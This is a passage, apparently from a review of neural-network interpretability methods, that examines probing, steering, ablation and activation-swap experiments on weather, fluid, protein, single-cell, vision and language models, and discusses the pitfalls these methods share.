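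The shuffling test is also too easy to pass. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, and shuffling removes that trend. Any feature whose activity steadily rises or falls will correlate more strongly with the real enstrophy than with shuffled values, even if it responds to something unrelated, such as how blurred the dye has become. Comparing the features with enstrophy curves from other simulations would be a stricter test.

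The features' roles were also unstable. Feature 8245 marked similar regions in two simulations at time step 15, but the resemblance didn't last. In a third simulation, even the most highly correlated features showed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald caution that the instability may come from the autoencoder or from studying a single layer, so it doesn't show that Walrus lacks a stable representation of rotation. Their results don't conflict with the steering experiments, because the two groups examined different layers with different methods.

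### A cyclone feature in a weather model

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, combined the two approaches on GraphCast, DeepMind's 36.7-million-parameter weather model. Among 4,096 features from the middle of the model, they found one that was active around tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 on F1, a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. They then multiplied the feature's activation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm strengthened as the factor increased, mostly along roughly the same path. The forecasts largely conserved mass and kept pressure in balance with the weight of the air, except at the factor of 1.5, which made the storm grow out of control. At intermediate factors, the winds around the eye also matched the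 pressure differences that drive them.

This is stronger evidence of normal use than the Walrus steering, because multiplying a feature changes a value that the model produced and leaves the feature at zero wherever it was inactive. Factors as close to 1 as 0.95 and 1.05 also keep the activations near their usual values. But MacMillan and Ouellette don't report scaling other features for comparison, and they acknowledge that later layers may have corrected the winds and pressures after the intervention. Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast does not receive as input, but MacMillan and Ouellette did not intervene on them, so that result is only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast, and many of its features also followed daily and yearly cycles, so such cycles are weak evidence that the model learned anything.

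### Why a steerable direction may not be one the model uses

Steering shows that the later layers respond when someone changes the activations along a direction. For the network to rely on that direction, its own activations must also vary along it from one input to another, and this variation must affect the output.

Suppose we add a third hidden number, $x_3$, to the toy network with output $3x_1$, so that the output becomes $3x_1+4x_3$. Suppose also that $x_3$ is zero for every real input. Adding 2 to $x_3$ always raises the output by 8, so anyone with access to the activations can reliably steer the network with it. But exchanging $x_3$ between two real inputs replaces zero with zero, and ablating it changes nothing, because the network never uses $x_3$.

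A direction obtained by subtracting averages has another problem, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. The original network had only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output was $3x_1$. Suppose $x_2$ measures vorticity, and $x_1$ measures something that often accompanies it, such as a steep pressure gradient. If the average hidden state is $(2, 5)$ for flows with vortices and $(0, 1)$ for smooth flows, the difference is $(2, 4)$. Adding this difference to a hidden state raises the output by 6. A researcher might conclude that the network relies on vorticity, but the whole increase comes from adding 2 to $x_1$.

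Strong steering can also create activations that no real input produces, so it is more informative to make small changes or changes that stay within the range found on real inputs.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a network may rely on features that a particular kind of steering can't control. Hu, Glatt and Liu studied a network that predicts the regular train of vortices behind a cylinder, and tried to shift the vortices in time by about a third of a cycle (*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, 2026). Some of the network's SAE features came in pairs that oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Rotating such a pair by an angle $\varphi$ turns $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ into $(\cos(\theta+\varphi), \sin(\theta+\varphi))$, which is the same oscillation at a different point in its cycle.

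Rotating the pairs reduced the squared error between the prediction and the shifted flow by 26.1%. Adding the best constant to individual oscillating features reduced it by 0.0%, and holding them at a constant value made it almost six times as large. Hu and colleagues tuned the rotation on the same simulation they used to evaluate it, so the reduction may be smaller on other simulations. Someone who tried only the usual method of adding a constant would have found no effect and might have concluded that the network didn't use these features.

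A better test of whether Walrus relies on the vorticity direction would be to take two real flows that differ in vorticity and, in a middle layer, replace one flow's activation component along that direction with the other's. If Walrus relies on the direction, the vorticity of the predicted flow should shift toward that of the flow that supplied the component.

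## Biological features in protein and cell models

Before they altered anything, Chen and colleagues knew from the Doppler law how the radar network's output should change. Biologists who study protein and cell models often have no such law, because they hope the model has learned something they don't yet know. They can compare the model's features with existing databases, but a feature that matches nothing there could be a discovery or noise.

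A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that many protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in hidden words. Other models generate a chain one amino acid at a time. Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels, and both learn to predict missing parts of their input.

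### Matching features to a protein database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model that fills in hidden amino acids. The autoencoders convert the activations of each layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites and zinc fingers, from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. They matched features to annotations on 25,000 proteins and checked the matches on another 25,000.

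Simon and Zou scored features using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that carry the annotation. Recall is normally the share of annotated positions where the feature is active, but this penalises features that mark a small part of a long domain (a section of protein with its own structure or function). One feature marked two amino acids in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set, with no false positives, but its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised this feature's recall to 1.

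Up to 2,548 autoencoder features per layer matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. But the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, and the difference in percentages is smaller. At best, 25% of features matched, compared with 14% of neurons. The features covered up to 143 kinds of annotation and the neurons 15. This difference is more impressive, although a larger set of features also has more chances to match something.

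The best control in the study was a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. An autoencoder of the same size trained on this copy produced hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for the more complex annotations. The matches to complex annotations therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, unlike the daily and yearly cycles that also appeared in an untrained weather model.

Simon and Zou tested steering on a much smaller scale. Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of the features were active on this pattern. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short chain with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. Increasing any of the three features at the glycine alone made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Three other features, which detected glycine in general with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.995, affected only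 the steered position.

This comparison is informative because both sets of features concern glycine, but only the periodic ones affected the next repeat. However, it covers only six features and one very simple pattern. Simon and Zou say that steering more complex biological features is hard to evaluate, so almost all of the matched features remain untested.

### Three claims about one feature

Even when a feature matches an annotation, separate experiments are needed to show that the model relies on the feature and that the biology is as the feature suggests. For example, Simon and Zou's feature 939 marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes.

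To establish that a feature matches a biological label, researchers need to compare the two on new proteins. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated feature 939 had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. But a good match on one collection may not hold on another. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for models of DNA, tested a feature of the model Evo 2 that earlier work had linked to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier that also used Evo 2.

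To test whether ESM-2 relies on feature 939, researchers could hide amino acids in known Nudix boxes, remove the feature, and see whether the model predicts the hidden ones less accurately. If the model relies on the feature, removing it should reduce accuracy more than removing other, equally active features. Simon and Zou don't report this experiment.

Simon and Zou suspected that Swiss-Prot had missed a Nudix box in B2GFH1, the protein without a label, and found that InterPro, another database, lists one there. That makes a missing label likely. But InterPro classifies proteins largely by their sequences, so its entry doesn't show that this protein works as a Nudix enzyme. A laboratory could test that by making the protein, replacing the marked amino acid and measuring whether the enzyme stops working. The result would be valid whether or not ESM-2 relies on the feature.

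The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes attention heads in protein models that mostly connect amino acids close together in the folded protein. Up to 63% of the strongest connections were between such amino acids, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this does not prove the models rely on protein structure to make their predictions.

### Antibody features that predict a gene but don't control it

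Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, tested directly whether features that match an annotation can control the output. They worked mainly with p-IgGen, a 17-million-parameter model that generates antibody sequences. The body assembles the gene for an antibody's heavy chain from V, D and J segments. The J segment comes from one of six genes, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6, and IGHJ4 is the most common. The researchers tried to increase the share of generated antibodies that used IGHJ4.

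They began with a standard autoencoder, which keeps the 32 most active features at each position. In p-IgGen's last layer, the best feature for IGHJ4 had an F1 of 0.752, while labelling every antibody as IGHJ4 would have scored 0.513. They steered with each of the top three features at various strengths and generated 1,000 antibodies each time. The share of IGHJ4 antibodies changed unpredictably.

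Where the features were active suggests a reason. Two of the three responded to amino acids that all human J genes share, when the sequence just before them was typical of a particular gene. If the model writes the chain in its usual order, it has already written most of what distinguishes IGHJ4 by that point. The features would then reflect which gene the model has used, but become active too late to influence that choice. Haque and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the autoencoder split one general feature into several narrow ones that have to change together.

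They then tried an ordered autoencoder, whose training forces the earliest items in its dictionary to capture as much as possible on their own, and this time steering worked. Adding more of item 12, associated with IGHJ4, raised the gene's share (r = 0.94 between steering strength and share). Adding more of item 49, associated with the gene's absence, lowered it (r = −0.71). The steered sequences still looked like antibodies by several measures. Steering for IGHJ6 also worked in two other models, ProGen2-OAS (r = 0.99) and IgLM (r = 0.81). These correlations measure how consistently the share followed the steering, not how much it changed.

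The contrast is good evidence that a feature's accuracy as a detector doesn't predict how well it works for steering. It is weaker evidence that ordering caused the improvement, because the two autoencoders differed in dictionary size and in the number of training sequences (100,000 for the ordered one and 1.8 million for the other). Haque and colleagues also don't report steering with random directions.

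The results also don't settle which features p-IgGen relies on. The last layer had the weakest detectors of IGHJ4, while the best features in the three earlier layers had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95. The researchers write that steering failed in those layers too, but don't show the data. A network can also rely on features whose effect appears only when several are changed together, as Hu and colleagues found for vortices. The successful steering doesn't settle the question either because, as discussed for Walrus, a direction can push the output without normally determining it. A better test would swap the values of item 12 between two partly generated antibodies that are about to receive different J genes, and check whether the genes change too.

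### Gene regulation or co-expression

The main question about single-cell models is whether they have learned which genes control which. Transcription factors are proteins that turn genes up or down. A factor and the genes it controls are often co-expressed, meaning that their activity varies together from cell to cell, but so are two genes controlled by a third. A model that only has to fill in missing values in a cell's gene-expression profile can use co-expression without having learned what causes it.

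Some researchers have interpreted a model's attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea against knockdown experiments, in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure which others change. For each knockdown, he ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention and calculated how well the ranking picked out the ones that changed. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for two human cell lines.

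| Predictor | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Ordinary correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple statistics for each gene, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these statistics | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The simple statistics are a gene's average activity, its variance and how often it goes undetected. They contain no information about which gene the biologists knocked down, so they can't reflect regulation by that gene. Genes that vary a lot are probably just more likely to show a change after any knockdown. Garg calls this baseline the floor, and attention does no better. The K562 data alone include about 560,000 pairs of genes, enough for the study to have detected even a small improvement.

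The accompanying ablation experiment is much less convincing. Kendiukhov disabled the attention heads that best matched a database of known regulation, up to 50 of Geneformer's 324. The AUROC stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, so he concludes that these heads make no causal contribution. However, a supplementary table suggests that he calculated the AUROC from the remaining attention, not from the model's predictions.

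The results support this reading. The starting score of 0.704 belongs to the attention in layer 13. Disabling every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, did not change the score at all, as expected if the score came from layer 13's attention, which the model computes before any of those parts. Disabling the feed-forward network in layer 8, which comes earlier, did change the score. In a separate check, flattening the attention patterns of the "regulatory" heads changed Geneformer's output about 23 times as much as flattening those of random heads. The output may therefore depend on these heads after all, though not necessarily because they represent regulation.

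In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on all 18 layers of Geneformer and labelled each feature by comparing the 20 genes where it was most active with five biological databases. About 52% of the 82,525 features got at least one label. Such labels are fairly easy to get. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, which studies another single-cell model, reports significant labels for about 64% of SAE features but also for about 34% of the raw activations.

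Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-labelled features one at a time at layer 11, using 200 cells for each. He compared the effect on the output at genes covered by the feature's label with the effect at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. The ratio exceeded 2 for 30 features, and for six of those it exceeded 10.

Part of this effect comes from the method itself, because the labels come from the genes where the feature is most active, and removing a feature directly alters only the positions where it is active. The largest changes would therefore tend to fall on the labelled genes even if Geneformer made no use of what those genes have in common. Removing random directions of the same size at the same positions would show how much of the ratio this explains. The same experiment on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, but Kendiukhov had to enter the same activity level for every gene because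 he had not saved the real levels, so the result is weak evidence about how scGPT works on real cells.

In his last test, which returned to regulation, he gave Geneformer cells from 100 knockdowns, 48 of them of transcription factors, with 20 cells for each. At least one feature changed in 92 cases, which is unsurprising because the input had changed. For only three of the 48 factors did the changed features match the genes that the factor is known to control. After he retrained the autoencoder on cells from more tissues, five factors matched, none of them among the original three. A false-positive rate of 5% per test would produce two or three matches by chance.

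These features therefore give almost no evidence that Geneformer represents which genes a factor controls. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in the model, because retraining the autoencoder helped so little. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. An average knockdown changed only about 2.5 features and the database of known targets is incomplete, so the test could have missed regulatory information that the model encodes.

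### Features as hypotheses for the laboratory

A feature can be worth testing in a laboratory even if the model does not rely on it. The toy network's unused $x_2$, for example, could have measured something real. When biologists use a model to choose what to test, the experiment supplies the evidence, so the model only has to provide better candidates than they would otherwise have. Suppose one in 50 positions is a binding site, but among the positions that a feature marks, one in five is. A laboratory that tests the marked positions will find a site about every five attempts instead of every 50, whether or not the model relies on the feature.

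Better candidates would be valuable because experiments are slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 in 2025. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, recommend SAE features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* gives an example from nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat resistance marked known stabilising factors, such as certain chemical bonds, and amino acids that nobody had yet linked to stability. Simon and Zou used one labelled protein to propose binding sites in related bacterial enzymes, but say the proposals still need validation.

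*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that replace one amino acid in a protein. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature linked to a known function, the more function the protein lost in existing laboratory measurements. The researchers had not used those measurements to find the features. This result connects the features to protein function but doesn't show that ESM-2 relies on them.

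The defence requires the feature to do better than simpler methods, and Kendiukhov's attention results show that this is not guaranteed. A list of the most variable genes would have predicted which genes respond to a knockdown better than Geneformer's attention did. For proteins, a natural comparison is how little each position differs between related species, since evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that matter.

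When researchers use a model for design, it matters whether the model's output responds to a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that holding certain features at fixed values or removing them while a model generated enzymes increased the enzymes' predicted activity. This is evidence that the features can be used to control the model, but researchers would have to test the enzymes themselves to find out whether they work better.

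## Object counts in a vision transformer and the limits of intervention tests

In most cases so far, a probe found a quantity that the network did not seem to use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects and found both this mismatch and its opposite, activations that affect the answer even though a probe finds little in them. Their results are also a good introduction to how interventions can mislead.

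### Counting squares and rectangles

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, here called a token. Every layer updates these tokens, and attention lets each token take in information from the others. An extra token, called CLS, does not represent any patch, and a standard model computes its answer from CLS alone.

Huang and Chang fine-tuned a standard 12-layer model, pretrained on photographs, to count from one to ten. Their images contained black squares that covered one patch and black rectangles that covered three. They used 1,000 images, 100 for each count, and held out a quarter of them from training. The network learned to count correctly in all 1,000.

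The main experiment used two images. One contained only square A, and the other also contained rectangle B, so the correct answers were 1 and 2. At each layer in turn, Huang and Chang replaced a token from one image with the matching token from the other. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

| Token | Layers where swapping it changes the answer | What the probes find |
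|---|---|---|
| Patches where B is present or missing | Early | Very little about the count in early layers |
| Square A, present in both images | Middle | Some information in middle layers, over 90% accuracy only in the final ones |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% accuracy from the middle layers onwards |

Surprisingly, swapping square A's token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1, even though A is in the same place in both images. The images differ only in B, so by this stage A's token must carry some information about B.

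### Why the probes and the swaps disagree

Object tokens still encode the count in the final layers but no longer affect the answer. After the last layer they cannot affect it, because the network computes its answer from CLS alone. In the layers just before the last, CLS could still take in information from the object tokens, but it seems to have stopped doing so. The count probably reaches these tokens because the same weights process every token, so the attention that collects the count for CLS also collects it for the other tokens. Background tokens also encode the count in the final layers, as this explanation predicts.

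The count is readable in CLS itself from the middle layers onwards, but swapping CLS there has no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention still writes information from the object tokens into CLS, which would override the transplanted count. If so, the experiment doesn't show that the network ignores the count already in CLS, because later layers could restore the original count from the unchanged object tokens. A better test would swap CLS and the object tokens together and compare the effect with that of swapping the object tokens alone.

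The middle-layer object tokens show the opposite pattern, a strong effect with a weak probe score. A token can strongly affect the answer even if it predicts the total poorly. Suppose the answer is the sum of ten independent numbers with equal variance, each stored in its own token. A probe on one token then predicts the sum with an R² of only 0.1, but swapping that token changes the answer by exactly the difference between its old and new values.

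The design of the experiment probably widened this mismatch. The probes had to distinguish ten counts, while the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. The probes also had only about 750 training examples, and each token consisted of 768 numbers, so they could easily miss a weak signal.

Tests with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens do not hold the exact count. One image contained a rectangle and three squares, and its partner contained only the rectangle. Transplanting the rectangle's token from the fuller image at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) raised the answer from 1 to 2, not to 4. Transplanting one square's token as well raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but transplanting two squares' tokens never produced 4. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. All the results come from one trained network, and Huang and Chang describe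 their account of its attention as preliminary.

### Later layers that compensate

Swapping CLS has the same weakness as changing one of several redundant copies. If the rest of the network compensates for the change, a quantity that the network uses will look unused.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer, and also by how much that score dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although it would be expected to be at least as large, since later layers that depend on the original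 output may fail too.

This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. When the researchers removed the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. If a layer contributes 4 to the score and later layers make up 3 when it is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 1. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, did not cause the compensation, because this model was trained without it.

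The repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual attention heads in several model families, using a million tokens of ordinary text. The models compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, but only partly and inconsistently. Ablation therefore tends to understate a component's importance by an amount that varies from case to case.

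The result also depends on what replaces the original activation. Suppose a component's output is 5 on one prompt and 4 on average. Setting it to zero changes it by 5, while setting it to its average changes it by only 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes the common kinds of ablation as different doses in this sense, and argues that an ablation can both underestimate a component and misidentify what it did.

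*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this problem by first removing the components that seem to do a task, then looking for others that have become important in their absence. This can reveal backups that have almost no effect while the main components are working.

### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also make a network do something it never normally does. Suppose a network copies its input $x$ into two hidden numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $3h_1-2h_2$, which equals $x$ on real inputs. For an input of 2, the hidden state is $(2, 2)$ and the output is 2. Replacing only $h_1$ with its value from an input of 5 changes the hidden state to $(5, 2)$ and the output to 11. No real input produces unequal hidden numbers, so the 11 is a poor guide to how the network treats real inputs. Replacing both numbers gives the correct output, 5.

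The example shows that interchange can combine old and new parts into an unnatural activation, even when the network itself produced every value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found unnatural activations with several common interventions. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part, but others activate hidden pathways and change the output for reasons that don't apply on ordinary inputs.

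The same work proposes training interventions to stay close to natural activations, but it has tested this only in simple settings and offers no general way to tell harmless departures from harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines that problem and points out that researchers don't know in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so they have nothing to check a detection method against.

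### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Researchers often don't know which direction to swap, so they train one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping along it makes the network give the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction can succeed by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

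Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is zero for every input, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, the donor is 5, and we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The two hidden states differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along this direction, so the swap adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$. The new state is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2\times2+1=5$, which matches the donor's answer even though $h_3$ has not changed. The difference between the inputs came from the unused copy in $h_1$, and it affected the output through $h_2$.

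Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that position to copy the other name.

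Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, just after layer 8. The feed-forward part has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on later layers. They removed the part of the learned direction that lay in these dimensions and repeated the swap with what was left. They made a similar split for the residual stream.

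The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ineffective portion | 13.5% | 127.5% |

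In the feed-forward part, replacing the activation along a single direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation had almost none. Removing the ineffective portion of that direction eliminated most of the effect, which shouldn't happen if the direction carries the signal by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that the test would also reject $h_3$, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. They split this direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, into an ineffective part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and an effective part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, swapping along the effective part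 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the swap adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the single output. So the toy network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the directions.

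Wu and colleagues also treat the feed-forward swap as a null result because it made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. This seems too strict. GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and cutting its log-odds by 46.7% reduces that to about 6.5 to 1. Several components contribute to the choice, so no single one has to reverse it. The 46.7% shift is also hard to explain as a normal function of the feed-forward part, because replacing all of that part had an effect of −8%.

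Their objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction trained this way can simply learn to produce the other answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of intervening along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. This check doesn't require settling what counts as an illusion. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part's effect can exceed the whole effect only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the network with two copies of $x$, swapping $h_1$ alone changes the output by +9, swapping $h_2$ alone changes it by −6, and swapping both changes it by +3.

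Training methods that reward larger effects tend to find directions like $h_1$. In a test where Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, judged film reviews, intervening on a direction trained with DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole activation at that point. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation. So a larger effect from a learned direction is not by itself stronger evidence. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious either, since GPT-2's residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

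### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for linear directions, but a network might store a variable in a more complicated form, such as the product of two units, which a linear probe can't read. A researcher could therefore use a nonlinear alignment map, which converts an activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates, then applies the inverse map to turn the result back into an activation.

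Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test useless unless something limits the map. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. The activations at each layer can be set to produce any output.
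4. The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map always makes the algorithm match the network perfectly. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them. After a swap, it can return an activation that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

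Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models on the same name-completion task, which only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned. Nonlinear maps matched a simple algorithm for the task perfectly even in networks with random weights. They also worked for the smaller models that couldn't do the task, though less well after training. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly only once the model had finished training, and the map's score roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

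The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. But the experiments scored the maps on held-out examples, so testing on new data of the same kind does not solve the problem. For one algorithm on a different task, even the nonlinear maps scored only about 50%, but Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too simple.

As with probes, an untrained network is a useful baseline. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but it can miss variables stored in other ways. For now, the linear restriction seems a reasonable default for large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends this kind of test, reported no known case of a pretrained language model using a variable stored nonlinearly, although researchers had found such a variable in small networks trained to repeat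 sequences.

### A concept that correlates with the one in use

Even a linear probe and a perfectly natural swap can lead to a false positive. Suppose the hidden state holds only $x_1$ and the output is $3x_1$. Let

$$c = 0.9\,x_1+\sqrt{0.19}\,e,$$

where $x_1$ and $e$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $c$ also has variance 1, and its correlation with $x_1$ is 0.9. The network has no information about $e$, so it holds nothing specific to $c$.

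As in the earlier example of correlated quantities, a linear probe for $c$ reaches an R² of 0.81 by rescaling $x_1$. Replacing the hidden state with a donor's changes the output by $3(x_1^*-x_1)$, where $x_1^*$ is the donor's value. The correlation between this change and the true difference in $c$ is again 0.9. A researcher who didn't know about $x_1$ would see both the probe and the intervention succeed, and might conclude that the network represents and uses $c$.

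Varying $c$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed reveals the mistake. With $x_1=1$, changing $e$ from 0 to 2 raises $c$ from 0.90 to 1.77, but the hidden state stays at 1 and the output at 3, so swapping activations between these two inputs changes nothing. On a set of inputs where $c$ and $x_1$ are independent, the correlation between the output change and the difference in $c$ falls from 0.9 to zero. Comparing the swap with random directions would not reveal the mistake, even in a network with many more hidden numbers, because the direction that the probe found does affect the output.

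The counting experiment has a similar ambiguity. Adding rectangle B to an image raises both the number of objects and the number of black patches. If squares and rectangles are equally common, the two numbers have a correlation of about 0.93 across the images. The finished network must distinguish them to answer correctly, but a middle-layer token might still encode the number of black patches rather than the number of objects.

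A different pair of images could separate the number of objects from the amount of black. One image could contain square A and a three-patch rectangle, and the other could contain square A and three more squares. Both would have four black patches, but the first would have two objects and the second would have four. If swapping A's token between the images moved the answer towards the other image's count, the amount of black could not explain the change.

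This remedy requires researchers to think of the rival quantity. That is easy for the counting images but harder for a concept such as danger in a medical question, where possible rivals include the topic, the urgency of the wording and the length of the prompt.

### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three levels taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Its example is a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

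| Evidence | What researchers find | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the kinds of prompt tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
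| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | A claim about that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

In the correlated example, the intervention supports the claim that the direction affects the output, but not that it stands for $c$. An intervention that changes the output also doesn't show that the network needs the changed component, because another pathway may be able to do the same job. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a component is enough to produce a behaviour and whether the behaviour fails without it, as Chen and colleagues did with their radar network.

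Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to test than those about activations. If a network involves no randomness, anyone can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and see the new answer. But to find out what the model would have answered if it had represented the request as less harmful, researchers must first know which change in the activations corresponds to "less harmful" and nothing else, which is usually what they were trying to learn.

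In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. The figure depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without implying causation, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

### Matched controls and selectivity

The usual control for an intervention is to repeat it on random directions, but this control can be too weak. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the squared length, so removing it changes the activation very little. A direction found by comparing groups of inputs may account for much more. A fairer control removes the same amount of activation along other directions.

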